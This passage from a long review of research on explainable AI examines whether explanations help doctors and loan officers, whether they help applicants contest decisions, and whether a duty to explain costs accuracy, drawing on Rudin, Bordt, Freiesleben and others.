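Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a more general argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They object mainly to stand-in models used to explain a black box, rather than to interpretable models, because a stand-in's explanations may have no causal connection with the black box's decisions. A doctor who reads such an explanation understands the stand-in but mistakes this for understanding the black box. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

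Babic and colleagues think that explaining an AI model to doctors leaves them worse off than knowing nothing about how it works, because ignorance gives them a reason to be careful, while a neat explanation may make them overconfident. People also turn scraps of information into stories. The researchers see evidence of how far a good story can mislead medicine in the long history of treatments that doctors adopted and later abandoned.

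Post-hoc explanations also do less for accountability than people expect. They approximate the model, so after a mistake they can point an investigator to the wrong cause. Many medical systems chain several black boxes together, and the investigator would have to combine partial explanations, each with its own errors.

The argument that explanations only approximate a model, which Rudin also makes, does not apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked against the model. The point about overconfidence doesn't depend on approximation, and the later experiments support it better. The radiologists who followed a correct AI diagnosis despite the wrong reasoning given for it made little use of the explanation they were shown.

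Babic and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may give researchers useful hypotheses to test. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would also want an interpretable model, even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. They object to making post-hoc explanation a condition for selling a diagnostic device, and would have regulators test how the device performs in the hands of its users.

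### How an explanation can raise accuracy and hide mistakes

Professionals over-rely on AI when they accept advice they should have rejected. Explanations can cause this because they normally give reasons only for the AI's answer. A tired doctor who reads three reasons for pneumonia and none against it will find the diagnosis more convincing, even if it is wrong. Checking the reasons takes effort, and seeing them listed gives the impression that they have already been checked. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the resulting misplaced trust the "white box paradox". *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

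Average accuracy can conceal the problem. Imagine a loan officer who decides 100 applications with advice that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and an explanation that makes the officer more likely to agree with any advice:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 83 |

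The explanation has raised the officer's accuracy but made them worse at catching errors, which is the job the law gives to human oversight. The gain also depends on the model staying accurate. If a recession made the model right only half the time and the officer's habits did not change, the officer would make about 69 right decisions without the explanation and 65 with it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

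The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its output. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, people who could see the formula were less likely to catch the model's obvious errors. This complicates Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with interpretable models, because the formula described the model perfectly and still seems to have distracted people from asking whether the answer made sense.

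Newer experiments with language models have not reversed these findings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people made a decision after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Participants' accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation when the prediction was wrong, and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when the prediction was right. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

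*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examined how many people outperformed the AI they worked with. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 did. The share was similar when a language model added a neutral explanation, and lower when it wrote the explanation to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a risk for any law that rewards convincing explanations.

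Explanations of wrong AI advice have had mixed effects on clinicians. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice or otherwise did the most harm when the AI was wrong. In two others, explaining wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. The harm from following wrong advice can exceed the benefit of following correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, correct AI advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%.

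### When explanations do help

An explanation can improve a decision only if it tells people something they did not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) used this idea to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, which is hard to do unaided, and all three types of explanation reliably helped. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most readers can do this unaided, and the explanations contained little that would have improved their judgement and, unsurprisingly, made little difference.

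The person must also be able to check the new information quickly. If an AI warns that two drugs interact and points to the line in the patient's record where the second one appears, the doctor can read that line. A loan officer who is told that an applicant has made two late payments can look them up, and may find that one was the bank's own error. But the officer has no way to check a statement that debts contributed −0.11 to a score. When checking an explanation takes as long as deciding the case from scratch, a busy person will either skip the check or ignore the AI.

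People can learn from experience when to trust an AI, provided they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they had both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit.

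These figures are compatible with Haag's small positive effect because they use a different baseline. A doctor can do slightly better with an explanation than without one and still do worse than the AI alone. The figures also don't prove that feedback made the difference, because no study randomly assigned participants to receive it or go without, and the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

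If feedback does matter, lenders are badly placed to benefit. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. There is also little direct evidence on lending. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* uses predicting loan repayment as an example of a task with a right answer, and finds the evidence inconclusive on whether feature-based explanations improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance on such tasks.

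Explanations may also help people decide which cases to leave to the AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, professionals made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and delegated more often and with better results. The explanation came once, before the work began, so a provider could include a similar one in the instructions that Article 13 already requires.

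### The reply from medical researchers

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept many of these criticisms but deny that they justify giving up on explainable AI. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, but nobody concludes that science should abandon significance tests. Every technology fails in some circumstances, and the usual response is to identify those circumstances, improve the technology and train its users. European medical device rules already cover training in some detail.

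They also think Ghassemi and colleagues generalise too much from images. A doctor has to guess what a highlighted area of an image represents, because a pixel means nothing by itself, whereas an entry in a health record has a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. The doctor may also notice that the model has treated an alarming lab result as harmless, and decide not to trust that prediction.

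This is a good answer to the complaint that explanations are too vague to judge. It helps less against plausible but unfaithful explanations, which a doctor cannot detect without access to the model.

Critics of mandatory explanation often compare AI with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues prefer a comparison with X-ray machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because the machines can go wrong in ways the operator needs to control. AI can also go wrong, by being biased against particular groups or becoming unreliable when the patient population changes. Cinà and colleagues add that explanations can complement proof of effectiveness, since developers can use them to discard implausible models before paying for a clinical trial.

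However, they defend a research programme and the freedom to use its results. They grant that the field may not be mature enough for guidelines to strictly require particular techniques, and suggest letting developers choose a technique and asking them to justify the choice. Someone who opposes mandatory explanations in patient care could agree with nearly all of this.

### Explanations for the people who check the system

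Ghassemi's conclusion is narrower than her paper's title might suggest. She thinks explanations belong in audits, where people look for a system's flaws and biases before and during its use. With the pneumonia model, the same heat map can be useless to a clinician and valuable to an auditor. The clinician has a patient waiting and sees a single map with some bright areas over the bones. The auditor can look at a thousand maps, notice that the bones light up whenever the patient is old, and test whether the model relies on age by comparing its predictions for older and younger patients with similar symptoms. The auditor also knows the correct diagnoses, and a wrong explanation wastes an afternoon of the auditor's time without harming a patient.

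Cinà and colleagues would have doctors share the work with auditors. A doctor who keeps seeing odd reasons may be the first to notice that a model has stopped working at one hospital, and can report it. That is plausible, but it requires doctors to read explanations critically during a shift, and the experiments give little reason to expect that many will.

The AI Act leaves room for this division of labour, because Articles 13 and 14 do not clearly require a separate explanation of every output. A provider could tell doctors which patients the model handles badly, warn them when they see such a patient, and keep the heat maps for the people who test the system. If a provider wants to show doctors explanations, a regulator could reasonably ask for a trial that, like Jabbour's, includes some deliberately wrong advice, because average accuracy would not reveal whether the doctors had become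 worse at noticing mistakes.

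## Do explanations help people overturn wrong decisions about them?

Supporters of a duty to explain often hope that a letter explaining why a bank refused a loan will help the applicant prove the refusal was a mistake. Contesting a decision demands more of an explanation than recourse does, because the applicant has to show that the bank was wrong. The applicant also has only one letter to work from, whereas an auditor can compare a thousand heat maps, and the bank that wrote the letter would usually prefer not to reopen the case.

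### The bank picks the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts explanations given when both sides want the same thing with those given when their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company has good reason to offer the most informative explanation it can find. A bank knows that an applicant may use its explanation as evidence against it, so it has a reason to give one that is hard to dispute. It can do this without lying, because many explanations fit the same decision and nobody can prove which one is right.

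To see how much choice a company has in explaining a decision, Bordt and colleagues ran standard explanation methods on public datasets. They trained a model to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000, then explained its output for one person in four ways. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to capital gains. Counterfactual explanations allowed even more choice, since more than 100 different ones were true of each person in German credit records with 20 inputs.

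The choice of model also affects the explanation. On records of diabetes patients, two models of similar accuracy (71% and 74%) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom the models agreed. On the German data, the researchers generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model, and fewer than half of them worked on another model that was about as accurate.

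These demonstrations use small datasets and often a single person. They show that a bank could choose explanations strategically, but not that real banks do. Other researchers have found that a company acting in bad faith can also manipulate its explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on bad faith. A bank that in good faith prefers the method with the fewest complaints would give much the same explanations.

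### Why checking the explanation doesn't solve the problem

An independent examiner could rerun the network to check the bank's statement that the applicant would have got the loan with debts of £9,500. But dozens of other statements would pass the same test, perhaps including one about the applicant's postcode, and the test can't show that the bank should have reported the postcode statement instead. With access to the source code and training data, the examiner could catch crude tricks, but would still have no correct explanation to compare with the bank's.

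Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can rerun the network no longer needs the explanation. To find out whether the bank treats women worse than men, the examiner can run test applicants through the network and compare the results. The researchers advise examiners to do this and ignore the company's explanation, though they admit that nobody yet knows how much this testing can establish.

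This is convincing for examiners, but applicants can't rerun anything, and a true statement that suits the bank may still tell them more than they would otherwise know. The law can also limit the bank's choice of what to say. Regulation B, for example, forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. Bordt and colleagues direct their criticism at post-hoc explanations and expect interpretable models to be harder to abuse, but they knew of no research testing this where the two sides have opposing interests.

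### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Even a bank that wanted to correct its mistakes would need some way to recognise them. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and ask what an applicant would have to show to change the bank's mind by its own standards. They think most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court, so an argument the bank already accepts helps the applicant a lot.

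They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A refusal is wrong about the person if the applicant would have repaid. It is wrong given the person's data, *x*, if the true probability that someone with that data will repay, *p*(*x*), is above the bank's threshold for lending, *τ*. The bank doesn't know *p*(*x*), so it relies on a model's estimate, and it may also have recorded *x* incorrectly.

Suppose a bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 50%. If 40% of people with the same data as an applicant would repay, refusing them all is right given the data, but wrong about the 40% who would repay. If 60% would repay but the bank's network estimates 46%, the refusal is wrong given the data. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside the complaint that the bank's standard is unfair, for instance because the data reflect past discrimination.

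### An error somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found a good example in the German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help, so something is wrong, but the applicant can't tell whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval at 1,382.

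The researchers looked for an extreme case and used a deliberately overcomplicated model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A bank's model would probably behave less oddly. But the logical point holds for any model, and they prove it with an invented lender.

Each applicant to this lender has a credit score from 0 to 1 that equals their chance of repaying. The lender should therefore approve everyone who scores above 0.5. Its model estimates the chance of repaying as twice the score for scores below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the score for scores of 0.5 or more. The estimates rise and then fall, so the lender, which approves applicants with estimates above 0.5, approves everyone who scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

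| Credit score (true chance of repaying) | Model's estimate | Lender's decision | Right decision given the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant with a score of 0.20 receives a counterfactual explanation saying that 0.26 would have been enough. People this similar should get the same decision, so the applicant has correctly spotted a mistake. But the mistake is approving people who score 0.26, and the decision to refuse the applicant is right.

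LIME does no better. Around a score of 0.60, its formula matches the model perfectly, and each small improvement in the score lowers the estimate by twice as much. The estimate should rise instead, and the model's estimate of 0.80 is indeed wrong, yet the lender is right to approve the applicant. LIME gives exactly the same formula around a score of 0.90, where the lender wrongly refuses someone who would very probably repay. Neither applicant could tell from the formula whether the decision was right.

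Anchors, the method that looks for if-then rules, would produce the rule that the lender approves everyone scoring between 0.25 and 0.75. This conflicts with the correct rule that a score below 0.5 justifies refusal. The conflict reveals that the lender wrongly approves someone with a score of 0.49, but not that it wrongly approves someone with 0.55.

The Anchors example is less convincing than the other two because the correct rule doesn't cover a person with 0.55. If a correct rule did cover the applicant and the lender broke it, the decision would be wrong given the data. But anyone who knew that rule could prove the mistake from the decision alone, without the explanation. Rules without exceptions are also rare in lending, where heavy debts can outweigh even a very high salary.

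### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: predictive multiplicity, incorrect data, and overruling evidence that the model did not use.

A bank could look for predictive multiplicity by training its network 100 times, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random numbers that training starts from. Suppose all 100 versions are about equally accurate, but 60 would refuse a certain applicant and 40 would approve. If the right decision is to approve, 60 versions are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 40 are. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, this chance is at least the smaller of the two shares.

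Such a split can arise when all the estimates fall close to the pass mark, some at 0.48 and others at 0.52, which makes the applicant a borderline case. It can also arise when the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.8, which means the models have learned too little about people like the applicant to give a reliable estimate.

The smaller share can't exceed one half, so a split among the models cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The 40% also applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows what it decided. If refusal is the right decision, the 40 versions that approve are mistaken and the bank's refusal is correct. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also separates correctness from multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction. Unanimity doesn't prove a decision right either, since all 100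 versions may have learned the same mistake.

An applicant can still reasonably object to a refusal that depended on a random number. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Black and colleagues, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". The objection is a good reason to have a person review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically, because a bank that did so would approve every applicant who got different results from its models, including those who would default.

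The number of people who could use this argument is uncertain. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the predictions of many equally good models may overlap so much that the problem is far smaller than worst-case calculations suggest. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that providers calculate how much models' predictions conflict for each individual, which would identify the people affected, and links this to the Act's accuracy provisions. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to tell each applicant about any such conflict. They also want it to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the applicant, because otherwise it could pick models that support its decision, just as it can pick a convenient explanation.

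### Wrong data and missing facts

Incorrect data gives an applicant a much stronger case. Suppose the bank's records show two late payments, and the applicant can prove that one was the bank's error. If the network returns 0.51 with the record corrected, the bank can hardly defend its refusal, because it would have to reject its own model's output. Freiesleben and colleagues mention other errors, such as duplicate entries in a credit history, an out-of-date job status, or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. To find such errors and show that they mattered, applicants would need to see their data and try alternative values in the model.

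Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model did not use. The applicant who earns £30,000 might have a signed contract for a job that pays £45,000 from next month. If the network uses only current income, the refusal may be right given that data but wrong once someone considers the contract. The argument rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, taking more facts into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions about the person.

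The proof is less helpful in practice. A bank may have no model that can process a signed contract, let alone an ideal model, so a loan officer would have to judge how much the contract matters. Applicants would also submit the facts that help them and omit the rest, and the theorem doesn't cover evidence selected by one side. Some mistakes leave no evidence. For example, a person who would have repaid only because they later won the lottery could not have proved this when they applied.

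Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to most of this. They cite the right to state one's view and contest a decision, as well as recital 71, under which companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The GDPR less clearly entitles applicants to test alternative values, though the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives some support for this. The researchers concede that these measures could burden lenders and expose trade secrets, but reply that without them the right to contest a decision is empty, and that a company that cannot support that right should perhaps not automate the decision.

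### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish information that is enough to overturn a decision from information that is enough to trigger a review, and ask only whether counterfactual explanations can trigger a review. By that lower standard, the odd result at 1,382 might be useful after all, since it gives the bank a reason to review its decision.

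The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects a man named Kenji. One more year of experience would have got him the job, and so would being white. A company that reports the smallest change will tell Kenji about the experience, which is useful if he wants to apply again. To challenge the decision, he needs to know that his race affected it, which the company may never tell him. One explanation will rarely serve both purposes, because advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, and evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't.

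Even a thorough search by the company would sometimes miss the evidence. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since three characteristics give seven combinations to test and ten give 1,023. Many models also don't take race as an input, so the test would have to vary a stand-in such as the postcode.

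Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because the applicant, not the bank, would choose the counterfactual. The proposal would have suited Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whose poor results on employers' personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm could have asked whether a better test result would have won him an interview. If the answer was yes, he would still have had to show that his illness had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported him on the second point, but another applicant who got the same answer from the model might have no such reports.

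The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Applicants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows every detail of their own life but not which detail matters. A doctor finds out by asking good questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical training could do the same for applicants, though this would raise the cost considerably. People who understand the model can also adjust their applications to suit it, and the better-off are likely to find this easiest.

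For data errors, Huang and Grote prefer the simpler solution of asking people to check their records. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would alert her to the error, because she would see that she already meets the requirement. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. If it showed her the record and asked her to confirm it, she could find the mistake without any explanation of the model.

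Huang and Grote present their scheme as one possibility among several. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, they argue from principles and examples, and neither team tested whether real applicants would win more challenges this way.

### Reasons promised, approximations delivered

Babic and Cohen object more broadly to the laws themselves. Legislators promise people the reasons for a decision. Canada's Bill C-27, for instance, would have entitled them to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Companies then use a method such as LIME or SHAP to produce an approximation, which Babic and Cohen consider a plausible story made up afterwards. They call this substitution a "bait and switch" in their title.

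Their main analogy concerns a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone the judge released had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, which this prisoner had not. The clerk gives this as the reason, though the judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone released had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fit the decisions equally well. The explanation could also lead a campaign group to waste time attacking a diploma rule that doesn't exist.

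The analogy fits a stand-in model built from a list of past decisions. It fits LIME and SHAP less well, because they rerun the model on altered cases and so could rule out the T-shirt. The clerk could do the same only by asking the judge to decide the case twice.

Babic and Cohen also invent a law school that uses a neural network to select students from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. Under a straight-line approximation, an applicant with a test score of 175 would need a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. That line fits applicants with scores near 165, and LIME would produce a new one for this applicant. Babic and Cohen anticipate this reply and answer that a school is insincere if it gives every applicant a different rule, as applicants would discover by comparing letters. This criticism is fair if the school presents the line as its admissions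 rule, but less fair if the school tells applicants the range over which the line is accurate.

Babic and Cohen are more convincing when they insist on true reasons. Some scholars think a company need only justify its decision on any legitimate ground. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each sentence looks acceptable by itself, so a defendant who receives only the official reason has nothing to challenge.

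They tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake. They would not require interpretable models everywhere, because some would be less accurate. Where it applied, the ban would give the prisoner a more useful right than the right to receive a SHAP chart with the refusal.

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, worry that explanations may discourage challenges. Legal systems require reasons partly because officials tend to take more care over decisions they must justify, an effect that doesn't apply to a model. The researchers conclude that explanation methods do little for the person's right to a fair process but are very good at making the system look authoritative, so people may accept decisions they should dispute. The paper is a legal analysis and does not measure how refused applicants react.

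### What a weak explanation can still do

Counterfactual explanations can still be used for recourse despite these criticisms. An applicant who learns that they would have been approved with debts of £9,500 has a definite target, whether or not the original refusal was right. But the advice may no longer hold if the bank replaces its network before they reapply, and it often didn't hold when Bordt and colleagues switched models. Following the advice can also change other inputs, such as when someone pays off £2,500 of debt from savings and the bank scores savings too.

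A crude explanation can be enough to expose a wrong entry. If a bank's letter cites two late payments and the applicant made only one, the applicant knows what to dispute, even if the letter greatly exaggerates how much late payments mattered. The conflict of interest between the bank and the applicant matters less here because the bank, though it can leave out embarrassing reasons, can't steer the applicant away from an error it doesn't know about.

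An explanation may also reveal that a decision was made on an unlawful ground. A bank that knows a ground is unlawful will leave it out, so explanations will mostly expose companies that are careless or don't realise the ground is unlawful. For example, an employer might cite a personality test without having considered what it reveals about mental illness. To catch a company that hides its reasons, someone has to be able to test the model.

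Freiesleben and colleagues are right that an explanation alone seldom proves a mistake, but they go too far if they mean that explanations are useless for challenging decisions. The applicant with the disputed late payment needs a copy of the record and a reviewer who can correct it, rerun the network and reverse the refusal. The letter helps because the applicant learns from it which of perhaps a hundred entries to check first.

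## Does a duty to explain make AI less accurate?

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was a black-box AI that cured 90% of its patients but could not explain how it worked. The other was a human who cured 80%. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

If both rates hold in use, a ban costs 10 cures for every 100 patients. But the 90% comes from past patients, and the AI might do worse on future ones. Suppose there is a probability *q* that its cure rate silently falls to 60%, perhaps because a hospital's scanners differ from those that produced the training data. The expected number of cures per 100 patients is then:

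**90(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 90 − 30*q***

This equals the human surgeon's 80 when *q* is 1/3, so the AI is the better choice only when *q* is lower.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody notices the fall. Suppose the hospital noticed after the first 100 of 1,000 patients and sent the other 900 to the human surgeon. The cure rate in the bad case would then be 78% instead of 60%, and the AI would be the better choice unless *q* exceeded 5/6. With cancer, though, the hospital might need years to notice, because a tumour can return long after an operation that seemed to succeed.

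### What evidence would fix *q*?

The two cure rates may not be comparable. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, raises the possibility that the most difficult cases go to the human. Suppose both surgeons cure 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. If nine in ten of the AI's patients are easy cases, but only seven in ten of the human's patients are, the AI will cure 90% and the human 80%, even though they are equally good. A trial that assigned patients to the surgeons at random would remove this doubt.

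A trial in one hospital is still weak evidence of how the AI will perform in the next. If the AI failed in a third or more of hospitals, the chance of finding no failures in eight random hospitals would be under 4%, so finding none in all eight would be good evidence that *q* is below the break-even point. It would not rule out failures caused by a change that affects every hospital at once, such as a new model of scanner.

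Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust should rest on this sort of evidence. People should ask how a model behaves, including on data unlike its training data, and for that they need to be able to run the model at will, but they don't need to understand how it works inside. Shen accepts that an interpretable model has one advantage here, because people can sometimes learn from reading it what would otherwise take a great deal of test data to find out.

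Silent failures do happen. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine rather than the disease. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed a proprietary model's predictions that the air was ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Nobody picked these examples at random, so they don't provide an estimate of *q*, but they make it hard to assume that *q* is zero.

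### When explaining costs accuracy

Hinton's question is about a ban, but a duty to explain bans a black box only if it has no acceptable explanation. A bank that keeps its neural network and adds a SHAP chart to its letters makes exactly the same decisions as before. Adding a counterfactual, which the bank checks by rerunning the network, doesn't change the network either. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) note in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that many post-hoc methods leave the original model unaltered, which is why people hoped they would end the conflict between accuracy and explanation.

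A duty to explain can reduce accuracy when the law sets a standard that post-hoc explanations can't meet. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, set such a standard. A lender that followed it might have had to replace its neural network with a scorecard, and any resulting loss of accuracy would have been due to the duty. So critics who call post-hoc explanations worthless and also say that a duty to explain reduces accuracy are objecting to two different laws. A law that accepts a post-hoc explanation such as a SHAP chart may achieve little, but it doesn't make the model less accurate.

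Many researchers have assumed that transparent models are much less accurate than black boxes. When DARPA, the American military research agency, announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it asserted an "inherent tension" between a model's predictive accuracy and how well people can explain it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) still says that transparent models sometimes struggle to match black boxes. The philosopher Alex London has called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. London also compares black boxes with medicines that work for unknown reasons.

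### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be explainable. DARPA illustrated this supposed trade-off with a chart in which the most accurate methods were the least explainable, but the axes had no units and the points were not based on data. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, such as income, age or number of late payments. Simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such tables when the data is properly prepared.

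One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the reoffending tool with more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County in Florida and produced a model with three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of mistake. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is also a black box more because it is secret than because it is complex. However, Rudin also cites comparisons in which interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did, across many types of crime.

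A long list of inputs can also lower accuracy in practice. Rudin considers a case in which staff mistype 1% of entries. About 73% of forms with 130 independent entries would then contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

In another project, Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data, correcting those errors and retraining. After this process, the most accurate models were simple ones. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this kind of gain, so it may underrate interpretable models.

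In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan default and then to explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better than interpretable models on FICO's data, and a team that ignored the instruction and built an interpretable model won a prize.

### Why a simple model might be there to find

Rudin attributes these results to predictive multiplicity. Because any dataset is finite, many models can fit it about equally well. Researchers call the collection of all such models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to understand.

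Finding the simple model is a separate problem. CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

**share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules**

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of 3 rules that is wrong 33% of the time would score 0.36 and beat a list of 10 rules that is wrong 30% of the time, which would score 0.40. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without testing them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

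The formula includes a small trade-off, because λ is the amount of training accuracy the user will give up for a shorter list of rules. The shorter list is not necessarily less accurate on new people, since extra rules often fit chance patterns in the training data.

Rudin presents the Rashomon argument as a hypothesis. It doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task, and it is weakest where one kind of model clearly outperforms all the others, because few models then fit equally well. Rudin also admits that some tasks might require a black box, but had not found such a task in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

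Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it cannot reduce accuracy as the regulator measures it. The regulator would still have to decide which data to measure accuracy on and how small a difference counts as equal. Error Statistics observes that Rudin's proposal leaves open how to show accuracy and reliability.

### Newer comparisons on tables

Rudin's examples date from 2018 or earlier, and both interpretable and black-box models have improved since. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can see how the prediction changes with, for example, age or debt. After 68,500 training runs, the study concluded that there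 is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for data in tables.

There is a newer kind of black box, however, called a tabular foundation model. It is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, and it can make predictions about a new table without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) found that one such model beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In under three seconds, it outperformed a combination of the best of them that had been tuned for four hours.

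*TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, reports similar results. Foundation models did best on the smaller tables. Boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, still performed well, and other neural networks matched them when given enough computing time.

These results weaken Rudin's claim for small datasets, such as a hospital's records of a rare disease. They matter less to a large bank with hundreds of thousands of past loans, although newer foundation models can handle bigger tables. A general benchmark can't establish whether a particular lender would lose accuracy by using an interpretable model. Rudin's milder proposal, that organisations report how well interpretable alternatives perform on the same task, would provide that comparison.

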